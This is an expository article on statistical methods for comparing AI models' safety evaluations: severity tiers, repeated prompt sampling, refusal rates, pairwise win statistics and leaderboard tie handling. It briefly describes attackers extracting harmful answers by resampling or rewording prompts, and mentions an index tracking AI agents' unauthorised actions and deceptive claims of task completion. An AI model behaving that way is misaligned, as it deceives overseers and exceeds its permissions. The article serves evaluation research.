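*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) examines how much information about factual errors is lost in pass/fail scoring. Wang gave 21 open-weight models 10,000 questions in eight domains, such as law and history, and AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A 0 is a correct answer; a 2 is a moderate error, such as the wrong year for a major event; a 3 is an answer built around a wrong central claim; and a 4 is a major fabrication, such as an invented court case. The scale is ordinal because its nine levels are ordered descriptions, although Wang calls it continuous.

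The table shows four of the models' errors per 1,000 questions at or above each severity, as scored by the AI judges on a subset of about 4,000 questions. The last row is explained below.

| Severity | Qwen3-Next-80B | Mistral Medium 3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 592 | 589 | 587 | 586 |
| 1.5 or worse | 122 | 296 | 150 | 208 |
| 2.0 or worse | 56 | 161 | 69 | 100 |
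| 2.5 or worse | 10.8 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 18.3 |
| 3.0 or worse | 3.3 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 3.5 or worse | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Tail parameter b | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.12 |

On a pass/fail test, Mistral Medium 3 looks very slightly better than Qwen3-Next-80B. But it made nearly three times as many errors of severity 2.0 or worse, and more than twice as many of severity 3.0 or worse.

Wang summarises each model's severity distribution with b, a number that seismologists use to describe how quickly earthquakes become rarer as their magnitude rises. If N(m) is the number of errors of severity m or worse, the formula is

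log₁₀ N(m) = a − b(m − m₀),

where m₀ is a cutoff and the calculation ignores errors below it. When b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. A smaller b means they become rarer more slowly, so more of the errors above the cutoff are very severe.

Wang reports that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models have error rates within five percentage points of each other but values of b whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. That count uses "human-consensus" scores, and it drops to 31 with AI judges alone. The larger figure is hard to assess because the human study that the paper describes covers only 519 answers from 15 models, which make only 105 pairs. The paper also mentions human-consensus scores for 186,521 answers, but the appendix it cites for them reports results from the AI judges.

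A bigger problem is that the fitting method picks a separate cutoff for each model, which can make comparisons of b misleading. Wang's leading example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral 14B, which have almost the same error rate but very different values of b. DeepSeek's lower b supposedly means it has the worse tail, yet in the table it made no more errors than Ministral at any severity from 1.5 upwards, and fewer at most of them. The full results list a cutoff of 0.5 for DeepSeek, which includes all its errors, and 2.5 for Ministral, which includes only the worst. Using 2.5 for both gives b values of about 0.93 and 1.12, based on only 44 and 73 errors, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

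The parameter also depends on the spacing of the scale, because its formula uses the average severity of the errors above the cutoff. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking of models by b had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original. With five levels, the correlation was 0.16.

A simpler test in the same paper supports the main claim better. Wang compared how often models with similar error rates made errors of severity 3.0 or worse, and found significant differences in 58 pairs after correcting for the number of comparisons. This test only moves the pass/fail cut to a higher severity, so it doesn't need b or equal steps. It still relies on the AI judges, who flagged far more answers as severe than a human rater did in a pilot study. In a separate audit of answers scored 2.0, the judges had marked 15% to 55% too harshly, depending on the model, so some of the 58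 differences may come from the judging.

### A failure probability for each prompt

Even without severity tiers, an evaluator can learn more than a single failure rate by repeating each prompt. AI models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Each prompt therefore has its own failure probability, the share of attempts that would fail if the evaluator kept repeating it under the same settings. Estimating this probability for every prompt gives a distribution across prompts.

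A model's failure probability on each prompt is cardinal, even though each response only passes or fails. A probability of 0.2 produces twice as many failures on average as one of 0.1, so the values can't be renumbered arbitrarily as ordinal tiers can. Second-order comparisons are therefore meaningful again. For example, an evaluator can compare two models by their average failure probability on the worst 5% of prompts without assuming distances between tiers.

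In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B using a repeated-sampling method called Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST). Broadwater first sampled each prompt three times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. A deeper test used 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. An AI judge labelled the responses. Models with similar scores on the three-sample test differed by up to a factor of two in their failure rates on the deeper test.

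The longer version, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), lists 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, while the shorter paper lists about 225. On the shallow test, GPT-OSS scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 0.978. Over 9,000 responses per model at temperature 0, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%.

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can understate risk. But three samples per prompt should give the same average failure rate as 100, only with more noise. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because a response that doesn't clearly refuse a harmful request gets half a point in the shallow score but counts as a full failure in the failure rate. Scoring the deeper test the same way as the shallow one gives about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. Those are still well below the shallow scores, so something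 else probably differed between the tests.

The comparison also depends on what counts as failure. If only harmful responses count, Gemma fails 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS. Including responses that don't clearly refuse raises the ratio to 11.4. Including gibberish as well lowers it to 2.5, because 6.1% of GPT-OSS's responses were gibberish and almost none of Gemma's were.

In a follow-up study, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts, sampling each prompt five times in one run and 150 times in another. The overall failure rate hardly changed (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts on which the model failed at least once roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

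The same figures show that Qwen's failures are concentrated on a minority of prompts, since 73% of the prompts produced no failures in 150 attempts each. If Qwen had a 7.5% chance of failing on every prompt, each prompt would almost certainly have produced at least one failure.

Broadwater and Broadwater also tried to predict which prompts with no failure in the first run would fail in the second. There were 4,923 such prompts, and 790 of them failed at least once in the second run. A statistical model trained on the first run's results and the prompts' wording picked out a tenth of the 4,923, including about a quarter of the 790. Some of these failures may be grading errors, because the AI judge agreed with a human rater on only 80% of a sample of 200 responses.

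### Too few samples exaggerate the spread

The spread of failures across prompts matters, and an evaluator can easily misjudge it. For example, hypothetical model P fails 2% of the time on every prompt, while hypothetical model Q always fails on 2% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Both have an overall failure rate of 2%, so every binary comparison rates them as equal.

Trying each prompt once can't distinguish the models, since each would fail on about 2% of prompts. A few attempts per prompt can also mislead. With five attempts, P would fail at least once on about 10% of prompts, and each of those prompts would have an observed failure rate of 20% or more. P would seem to have a risky minority of prompts, although all its prompts are equally risky.

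If a prompt's true failure probability is p, its observed failure rate over N attempts has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. So, on average,

observed variance across prompts = true variance + average of p(1 − p)/N.

For P the true variance is zero, but the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points with five attempts per prompt, and 1.4 points with 100. An evaluator can correct the observed variance by subtracting the average of r(1 − r)/(N − 1) across prompts, where r is a prompt's observed failure rate and N is the number of attempts per prompt. This requires at least two attempts per prompt.

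The correction doesn't fix tail averages. With five attempts per prompt, the 5% of prompts on which P seems worst would have an average observed failure rate of about 22%, when the true figure is 2%. Evaluators can avoid this by using one batch of attempts to pick the worst prompts and a fresh batch to measure them. They should also give every model the same number of attempts, since a model with fewer tends to look more uneven.

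### When risk aversion points the other way

Once the probabilities are known, risk aversion seems to favour P. P's average failure probability is 2% on any fraction of its prompts, while Q's is 100% on its worst 2% of prompts and 40% on its worst 5%. P therefore second-order dominates Q.

But suppose an attacker can try the same prompt 50 times and needs only one harmful answer. On any prompt, P fails at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64. Q still fails on only 2% of prompts, however many times the attacker tries, so P is far more dangerous for this kind of misuse.

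| Outcome, averaged over prompts | Formula | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on one attempt | p | 2% | 2% |
| Expected failures in 50 attempts | 50p | 1 | 1 |
| At least one failure in 50 attempts | 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ | 64% | 2% |
| Failure on both of two attempts | p² | 0.04% | 2% |

The third row favours Q because, with two or more attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is *concave* in p: it rises steeply at first and then flattens out. Over 50 attempts, raising p from 0 to 2% adds 0.64 to the chance of at least one failure, while raising it from 2% to 100% adds only 0.36. So when two models have the same average failure probability, the one whose probability is spread evenly across prompts will eventually fail on more of them.

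The fourth row shows the opposite result. Suppose a user asks a medical question twice and follows the advice only if both answers agree. The user follows bad advice only if the model fails both times, which has probability p². This function is *convex*, meaning that it rises more and more steeply as p increases. Asking twice protects P's users from nearly all its failures but doesn't protect Q's users.

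The risk also depends on the attacker's behaviour. If the attacker tries 50 different prompts once each, each model fails at least once with probability 0.64. But an attacker who has already found one of Q's bad prompts will succeed every time by reusing it.

So cardinal probabilities aren't enough to compare the models. Replacing p with 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ keeps the prompts in the same order, just as renumbering keeps tiers in order, but P no longer has second-order dominance. Unlike a tier weight, the right formula depends on how people will use the model, which evaluators can investigate. They don't need to investigate this if one model has first-order dominance across prompts, because its average chance of at least one failure is then no higher than the other model's for any number of attempts.

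This kind of reversal happens with real models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models, 10,000 times each. With few attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. The order changed after 1,000 attempts, and by 10,000 Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, compared with 63.9% for Qwen.

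Such figures are reliable only if the judge is extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless responses, it would flag about 63% of the requests even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The judge's error rate was probably lower than that, at least on some models' refusals, since it flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B.

A failure probability also applies only to a prompt's exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst of 25 rewordings. An attacker who rewords a request after each refusal may therefore be much more likely to get a harmful answer than one who repeats the same wording.

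### Two meanings of refusal

The comparisons above assume that a failure is always bad. Evaluators often record refusals instead, and whether a refusal is good depends on the request. Suppose half the prompts are harmful and half are benign. A model that refuses only the harmful requests has a refusal rate of 50%, and so does a model that refuses only the benign ones. A single refusal rate therefore can't show which model is safer unless the requests are all harmful or all benign.

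Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the two kinds of request separately. The table gives results from tests run without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product adds to each conversation).

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% |
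| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% |

Fable 5.1 has the worst result in the first column and the best in the second, so ranking it against the others requires deciding how to weigh harmful help against needless refusals. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, its harmless response rate rose to 99.53%, but it also refused 0.34% of benign requests. The increase in refusals alone doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

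The first column gives the share of responses that didn't help with the requested harm, whether the model refused or steered the conversation somewhere safer, so it isn't a refusal rate either. A response can also refuse and still fail. In one test, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details about how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and says it flagged many such responses even though they discouraged drug use.

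Broadwater's judge has the opposite instruction, to count a safe answer to a harmful request as a failure unless it includes an explicit refusal. OpenAI trains its models to give safe completions, which could therefore fail Broadwater's test and pass Anthropic's.

A refusal that counts in a model's favour on a safety test can count against it on a capability test, where refusing usually means that the model didn't do the task. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. One counted every refusal as a failure, and the other included answers from Claude Opus 4.8, which took over when Fable 5 refused.

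## Human rankings, pairwise wins and tied pairs

When people vote on two AI responses, the result shows which one they prefer but not whether either is acceptable. If one response recommends that a user with chest pain wait a day before seeing a doctor and the other recommends waiting a month, nearly everyone would prefer the first, but following either could be fatal.

A tied vote doesn't show whether the responses were safe, because two excellent responses can tie and so can two dangerous ones. Ties are very common in safety tests, where most responses are harmless, so the size of any difference between two models depends heavily on how the evaluator counts ties.

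### Wins, losses and ties

The same kind of comparison works on severity tiers. We draw one response at random from each model, and the response in the milder tier wins. W is the share of such pairs that the first model wins, L is the share it loses, and T is the share that tie.

Models A and C each gave 1,000 responses, so pairing every response from A with every response from C makes a million pairs. A's 800 harmless responses each beat C's 210 failures, its 150 minor failures beat C's 50 serious or severe ones, and its 40 serious failures beat C's 4 severe ones. That gives A 175,660 wins, or 17.6% of pairs. C wins 16.6% by the same method, and the remaining 65.8% are ties.

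| Statistic | Formula | A against C | Value when models are level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of superiority | W + T/2 | 50.5% | 50% |
| Net benefit | W − L | 0.9 percentage points | 0 |
| Win ratio | W/L | 1.055 | 1 |
| Win odds | (W + T/2)/(L + T/2) | 1.019 | 1 |

The win ratio drops ties, while the probability of superiority and the win odds count each tie as half a win for each model. Net benefit includes ties in the total number of pairs but credits them to neither model. A's "win rate" could therefore be 17.6% of all pairs, 50.5% with ties split, or 51.3% with ties dropped. Both the win ratio and the win odds equal 1 when the models are even, but A's lead looks about three times as large in the win ratio (5.5% above 1) as in the win odds (1.9% above 1).

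The probability of superiority comes from the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks two groups' results together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The other three measures come from clinical trials. *Sample size determination for win statistics in cluster-randomized trials* (2025) credits net benefit to Buyse in 2010, the win ratio to Pocock and colleagues in 2012, and the win odds to Brunner and colleagues in 2021. Trials often have several outcomes of unequal importance. Under the standard rule described in *A Continuous-Weighted Win Ratio for Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2026), analysts compare two patients on the most important outcome first and move to the next outcome only if the patients tie.

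The choice of statistic affects how large a difference looks more than how strong the evidence for it is. *An IPCW Adjusted Win Statistics Approach in Clinical Trials* (2025) notes that tests based on the win ratio, win odds and net benefit are equivalent in large samples, because all three contrast the same two probabilities.

*Success-Odds* (2020) argues that the win ratio loses its intuitive meaning when outcomes are binary, and recommends the win odds (under another name) because they include ties. But in safety data, the win odds can make a halving of the failure rate look trivial. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 2%, about 97% of independent pairs tie, so the win ratio is 2.02 and the win odds are 1.02. The win ratio, however, doesn't show how rare failures are. Net benefit is exactly the one-percentage-point difference in failure rates. Publishing wins, losses and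 ties (W, L and T) lets readers calculate whichever statistic they want.

### Why the count favours A

A comes out slightly ahead even though it gave 10 severe responses and C gave 4. Each decided pair counts once, however large the gap between the two responses, so a serious response beating a severe one counts the same as a harmless response beating a minor one.

The count also weights the steps between tiers very unequally. When a response moves one tier milder, its ties with the rival's responses in the old tier become wins, and its losses to those in the new tier become ties. The gain is therefore half the rival's combined share in the two tiers. Averaging the profiles of A and C gives 7 severe, 43 serious, 155 minor and 795 harmless responses per 1,000. Against a rival with this average profile, moving a response from severe to serious gains (7 + 43)/2 = 25 points, and moving one from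 minor to harmless gains (155 + 795)/2 = 475.

The pairwise count treats the step from harmless to minor as 19 times as important as the step from serious to severe. C has the lower average badness only if the step from serious to severe is more than 1.67 times as large as the step from harmless to minor. Renumbering the tiers can't change a pairwise count, but the count still weights the steps according to how common each tier is. The rarer severe responses are, the less it matters to the count whether a response is severe or serious. For most safety purposes, the step from serious to severe should get more weight than the step from harmless to minor.

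When one model has first-order dominance over another, it always wins more of their pairwise comparisons than it loses. Two independent draws from model B are equally likely to beat each other. Replacing the first draw with one from A is like moving some of B's responses to milder tiers, which can only improve that draw's chance of winning. A wins 21.3% of pairs against B and loses 15.9%.

Winning more pairs than it loses doesn't mean that a model dominates, since A does so against C even though their profiles cross. Statisticians call winning more pairs than losing *stochastic precedence*, which del Barrio and colleagues discuss as one way of relaxing dominance.

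### Cycles

Pairwise wins may not produce a ranking. Suppose a rubric has nine tiers, and three models each spread their responses evenly over three of them.

| Model | Tiers | Beats | Winning combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2, 4, 9 | K | 9 beats 1, 6 and 8; 4 beats 1; 2 beats 1 |
| K | 1, 6, 8 | M | 8 beats 3, 5 and 7; 6 beats 3 and 5 |
| M | 3, 5, 7 | J | 7 beats 2 and 4; 5 beats 2 and 4; 3 beats 2 |

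Each model beats the next with probability 5/9. A company that replaced its model whenever a challenger won more than half of their comparisons would go from K to J to M and back to K, and would repeat this cycle indefinitely.

Pairwise counts can cycle like this because the weight they give each tier depends on the rival model. Average badness uses fixed tier weights, so it gives each model one number and can't cycle. Dominance can't cycle either. If tier 9 is harmless, Hammond dominance ranks M above J and J above K, although K beats M in most pairs. K's wins over M come from its responses in tiers 6 and 8, but under the doubling rule these don't make up for the third of its responses that are in tier 1.

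### The Bradley–Terry model

Public leaderboards usually turn pairwise votes into one score per model with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a positive strength s(i) and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s(i) ÷ [s(i) + s(j)].

A model's score is the logarithm of its strength. Only the gaps between scores matter, so a leaderboard can fix one model's score and measure the others relative to it. On the Elo scale from chess, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-scored model.

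The formula makes the strong assumption that odds multiply. If one model beats a second at odds of 2 to 1, and the second beats a third at 3 to 1, then the first beats the third at 6 to 1. This allows a leaderboard to rank models that were never compared directly, but it rules out cycles. If J, K and M are compared equally often, the formula gives all three the same score and predicts even odds for every pair.

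*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of one such leaderboard, lists this transitivity among the Bradley–Terry model's key assumptions, along with unbiased sampling of comparisons. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports tests in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. Glicko, a rating system from competitive gaming, gave more consistent results when they were spread unevenly.

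The basic model also has no place for ties. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper added a threshold, so that a judge declares a tie unless the difference seems large enough. With θ ≥ 1,

P(i beats j) = s(i) ÷ [s(i) + θs(j)],

and the probability of a tie is whatever remains after both models' chances of winning. In 1970 Davidson instead made ties proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

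P(i beats j) = s(i) ÷ [s(i) + s(j) + ν√(s(i)s(j))]

P(tie) = ν√(s(i)s(j)) ÷ [s(i) + s(j) + ν√(s(i)s(j))].

Setting θ to 1 or ν to 0 removes ties and gives back the original model. The next table shows each version fitted to A and C alone.

| Treatment of ties | Strength of A relative to C | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win to each model | 1.019 | 3.2 |
| Rao and Kupper | 1.033 | 5.6 |
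| Davidson, or ties dropped | 1.055 | 9.3 |

The million pairs are the same each time, so a reader who sees only the scores can't tell how much of a gap between them comes from how ties are treated.

Both extensions use one tie parameter for every pair of models, and both make ties most likely when two models are equally strong. Ties in severity tier needn't follow this pattern. Two independent responses from A fall in the same tier 66% of the time, compared with 51% for D. Either extension would have to predict the same tie rate for A and D, because each case compares a model with itself.

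### How leaderboards record ties

Arena, a website previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, shows users responses from two anonymous models and asks them to vote. LMArena (2025) released a data set of 140,000 conversations in which each vote is recorded as a win for one model, a win for the other, a tie, or "both_bad". The "both_bad" label separates some pairs of bad responses from other ties, a distinction that a Bradley–Terry score can't represent.

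Arena's *FAQ* explains that votes are used to compute a Bradley–Terry rating, but not how ties are counted. At release, LMArena described its ranking software as implementing the Bradley–Terry model and an extension for features such as writing style, but not a separate model of ties. Chatbot Arena's earlier method counted a tie as both a win and a loss for each model, which pulls the two models' ratings together.

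Arena now also collects some votes without ties. Since March 2026 it has converted 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting those votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it discards any of these battles that the user skips, "so every direct-battle vote is a decisive A-or-B preference". If users skip mainly when the responses seem equal, this has nearly the same effect as dropping ties. Arena corrects these votes for two other biases, towards the response on the left and towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat.

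Other organisations code the same kinds of vote differently. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users can choose "both good" or "both bad", but the ranking scores every tie as 0.5. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database entry for Arena's released votes, scores an ordinary tie as 0.5 and "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Zero is a reasonable score for a single bad response, but as the result of a comparison it misleadingly implies that the other model won.

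This could change which of A and C appears better. Of their million pairs, 632,000 tie because both responses are harmless, and 25,880 tie because both fall in the same harmful tier. If users call every harmful tie "both bad" and the evaluator scores it as 0 for A, A's average result falls from 50.5% to 49.2%, and C seems to be ahead. If the evaluator scores those ties as 0 for C instead, C's average is 48.2%, so whichever model is scored appears to be the worse one.

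Automated comparisons often don't record different kinds of tie. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, an AI judge chooses among five verdicts, and the instructions reproduced in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) include only one kind of tie, "relatively the same".

Leaderboards also use "tie" in a different sense. Arena counts two models as tied when their ranges of plausible ranks overlap. Such a tie reflects uncertainty about the scores and can occur even if no voter judged the two models equal.

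Huang et al. (2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003% of preferences could change which model ranks first on Chatbot Arena. Ties make up a far larger share of the votes, so a ranking that holds under only one way of coding ties deserves little confidence.

### What draws mean

Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally able. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between search agents and 30,000 between models that take images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. For each of four rating systems, they went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings.

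The rating systems predicted outcomes more accurately when they skipped updates after draws, even though the researchers still scored them on predicting draws. The average relative gain in accuracy was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect, so the gain didn't come from using less data. The absolute gain was small. For example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy on the search battles rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

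Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 text queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between two models' ratings hardly mattered, except that draws were 4% to 11% less likely in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps. This is decent evidence against the tie models above, which predict that draws become steadily rarer as the gap grows. But it is correlational, and the difficulty ratings come from a single AI model.

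The finding has a direct parallel in safety testing. Suppose an evaluator doubles the size of a test by adding prompts that both models handle harmlessly. All the new same-prompt comparisons are ties, so net benefit halves even though neither model has changed. The win ratio stays the same. A small net benefit may therefore mean that the two models are similar, or only that most of the prompts were easy.

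The tie rate also depends on the judge. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) had 12 language models compare arguments from a dataset of 13,952 human comparisons. Mistral-7B, a small model, declared a tie in up to 92% of cases when prompted to reason step by step, while larger models declared fewer. Showing the small and medium models worked examples reduced their ties, but some then tended to favour one side. If a judge turns half of all decisive results into ties at random, net benefit halves and the win ratio again stays the same. But a judge that misses some kinds of difference more often than others can distort both measures.

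"Both bad" votes supply some of the absolute information that preferences lack. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) reports how often Arena's users rejected both responses in battles between the top 25 models. The share was roughly 17–20% before reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem before answering), about 12% after OpenAI released o1, and about 9% in the latest period. On expert software prompts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. A ranking couldn't have shown this improvement, because it stays the same when every model improves equally.

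These figures aren't failure rates for individual models. If every pair of unacceptable responses led to a "both bad" vote, a rate of 9% could come from two models that fail on the same 9% of prompts, or from two that each fail independently on 30% (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). Some users probably vote for the less bad of two bad responses, which lowers the count. Users also choose their own prompts, so the trend reflects changes in what people ask as well as changes in the models.

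A response rated "bad" isn't necessarily harmful. A user may reject two jokes because neither is funny, and may vote for a response that helps with something dangerous. Arena has started to measure some kinds of bad behaviour separately. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a factuality ranking in July and, in October, an Alignment Index that tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion by AI agents.

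### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The calculation for A and C paired responses at random, as if the models had answered different prompts. Clinical trials usually have to do something similar, because each patient normally receives only one treatment. As *Who's Winning?* (2026) explains, the standard win probability compares a randomly chosen treated outcome with a randomly chosen control outcome. It depends only on the two groups' separate distributions, so it can't show how many patients would do better on the treatment. AI evaluators can give both models the same prompts and count how often one does better than the other.

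The two kinds of comparison can disagree. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025) points out that pairing the same individuals differently can change the win ratio enough to reverse the treatment recommendation. An invented test with three equally common types of prompt shows how this could happen with AI models.

| Prompt type | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| First | Serious | Severe |
| Second | Minor | Serious |
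| Third | Severe | Harmless |

R gives the milder response to two-thirds of prompts. S still first-order dominates R, because their profiles match except that S has harmless responses in place of R's minor ones. Dominance guarantees an advantage in pairwise comparisons only when the two models' responses are drawn independently.

A company that must use one model for everything should choose S if it cares about total harm, since S has the lower average badness under any weights that count minor responses as worse than harmless ones. If the company can identify the type of prompt in advance, it should send the first two types to R and the third to S, an option it couldn't have found from the profiles alone. It would then get one serious, one minor and one harmless response for every three prompts, and no severe ones.

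Two models with equal risk profiles can fail on different prompts. Suppose both answer the same 1,000 prompts, and each gives severe responses to 50 and harmless responses to the rest. If they fail on the same 50 prompts, every same-prompt comparison is a tie. If their failures don't overlap, each model wins 50 comparisons and the other 900 are ties. The net benefit is zero in both cases. But a user who checks one model's answer against the other's has some protection only in the second case, while an attacker who can use both models has 100 prompts that work instead of 50.

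A leaderboard gives only part of this information. Both models in an Arena battle usually answer the same prompt, but Stanford AIMS Lab notes that different pairs of models almost never share one. If a user continues after a tie, according to LMArena, two new models take over and each sees the previous response from its own side of the screen, so the two are no longer answering strictly the same prompt. After a decisive vote, both see the winning response. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, so these differences after ties affect only a minority of comparisons.

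With a fixed set of prompts, evaluators can publish a table that counts each combination of tiers, such as a severe response from one model and a minor one from the other. The row and column totals give each model's risk profile. The diagonal separates ties between harmless responses from ties between severe ones, and the remaining cells show how far apart the responses were when one model did better.

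## Several kinds of harm at once

A response can be both hateful and violent, and evaluators often grade each kind of harm on its own scale. Comparing models one scale at a time doesn't show how often the harms occur together.

Suppose models U and V each give 1,000 responses, of which 10% contain hateful content and 10% contain violent content. U's hateful responses are also its violent ones, while none of V's responses contain both.

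| Model | Both | Hateful only | Violent only | Neither | Any harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 10% |
| V | 0 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 20% |

Models U and V have the same separate rates, although V gives twice as many harmful responses and only U combines the harms. For two binary harms, evaluators can show the difference by also publishing the share of responses with both. The share with any harm is then the sum of the two rates minus the share with both.

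### Dominance on more than one scale

One response is at least as bad as another if it is at least as bad on every scale. A response that is only hateful therefore can't be ranked against one that is only violent.

A set of outcomes is *closed under getting worse* if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains every outcome that is at least as bad. Each such set is one way to define failure. On a single scale, these sets correspond to the cuts. With two binary harms, hateful and violent, there are four sets: outcomes with both harms, all hateful outcomes, all violent outcomes, and outcomes with any harm. (The empty set and the set of all outcomes don't count, because every model has the same share of its outcomes in them.) One model has first-order dominance over another if its share of outcomes is no higher in any of these sets and lower in at least one.

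*Ordinal Welfare Comparisons with Multiple Discrete Indicators* (Arndt, Distante and colleagues, 2012) uses this definition to compare child poverty across regions. It notes that dominance is still equivalent to moves to milder outcomes and to lower average badness, as it is on a single scale. *Multivariate Discrete First Order Stochastic Dominance* (Tarp and Østerdal, 2007) adds that the dominant population has a poverty rate no higher than the other's, wherever the poverty line is drawn across the scales.

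U and V are unranked because U has more responses with both harms, while V has more with at least one. A model can have a lower rate of each harm than another model without dominating it. In an invented example from Arndt and colleagues, the deprivation rate on each of two measures is 40% in one population and 50% in another. The first population doesn't dominate the second, because 30% of its people are deprived on both measures, compared with 25% in the second.

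### Whether two harms add up

Let w(h) be the badness of a response that is only hateful, w(v) the badness of one that is only violent, and w(b) the badness of one that is both. A harmless response has badness 0. U has the lower average badness if w(b) is less than w(h) + w(v). So the choice depends on whether two harms in one response are worse than the same harms in two separate responses.

People could reasonably disagree about this. A moderator who has to find and remove each harmful response has half as much work with U. But a response that both dehumanises a group and calls for attacks on it may do more damage than two responses that each do one of those things.

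A weaker test takes a side. It compares only *joint cumulative shares*, meaning the share of responses that are at least this bad on the first scale and at least that bad on the second. For two binary harms, it checks the shares for both, hateful and violent, but leaves out any harm. Average badness can be written as

w(h) × share hateful + w(v) × share violent + [w(b) − w(h) − w(v)] × share with both.

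If the bracket is never negative, those three shares are enough. The weaker test therefore assumes that combined harms are at least as bad as the sum of the separate harms, and it ranks V above U. Arndt and colleagues warn that economists often call this test first-order dominance too.

The assumption has a rationale when the outcomes belong to people. *Ordinal multidimensional inequality* (Sonne-Schmidt, Tarp and Østerdal, 2013) treats a change like the one from V to U, which leaves the separate rates the same but makes the outcomes coincide more often, as increasing inequality. This is because someone who is badly off in one way becomes more likely to be badly off in the other. As with Hammond transfers, that reason doesn't apply to responses, so the assumption has to be justified by the harm that combined content does.

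### Checking dominance by matching responses

The number of conditions grows quickly with the number of scales. On two four-tier scales, the boundary of a closed set is a staircase across a four-by-four grid, with four steps across and four steps down. There are 70 such staircases. One encloses nothing and another encloses everything, so excluding those two leaves 68 conditions.

| Scales | Conditions for first-order dominance | Conditions for the weaker test |
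|---|---|---|
| One with four tiers | 3 | 3 |
| Two binary | 4 | 3 |
| Four binary | 166 | 15 |
| Two with four tiers | 68 | 15 |
| Three with four tiers | 232,846 | 63 |

Nobody needs to check these one by one. If two models gave 1,000 responses each, the first does at least as well as the second in every closed set exactly when someone can pair up all the responses so that the second model's response is at least as bad on every scale. (The pairs needn't share a prompt.)

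A *linear program*, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, can look for such a pairing. Let p(s) be the first model's share of responses with outcome s, q(t) the second model's share with outcome t, and x(s, t) the share that the program pairs between them. The x(s, t) can't be negative, and they must be zero unless t is at least as bad as s. The program looks for values that satisfy

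sum of x(s, t) over all t = p(s), and sum of x(s, t) over all s = q(t).

For three four-tier scales, this means 1,000 variables and 128 equations instead of 232,846 inequalities.

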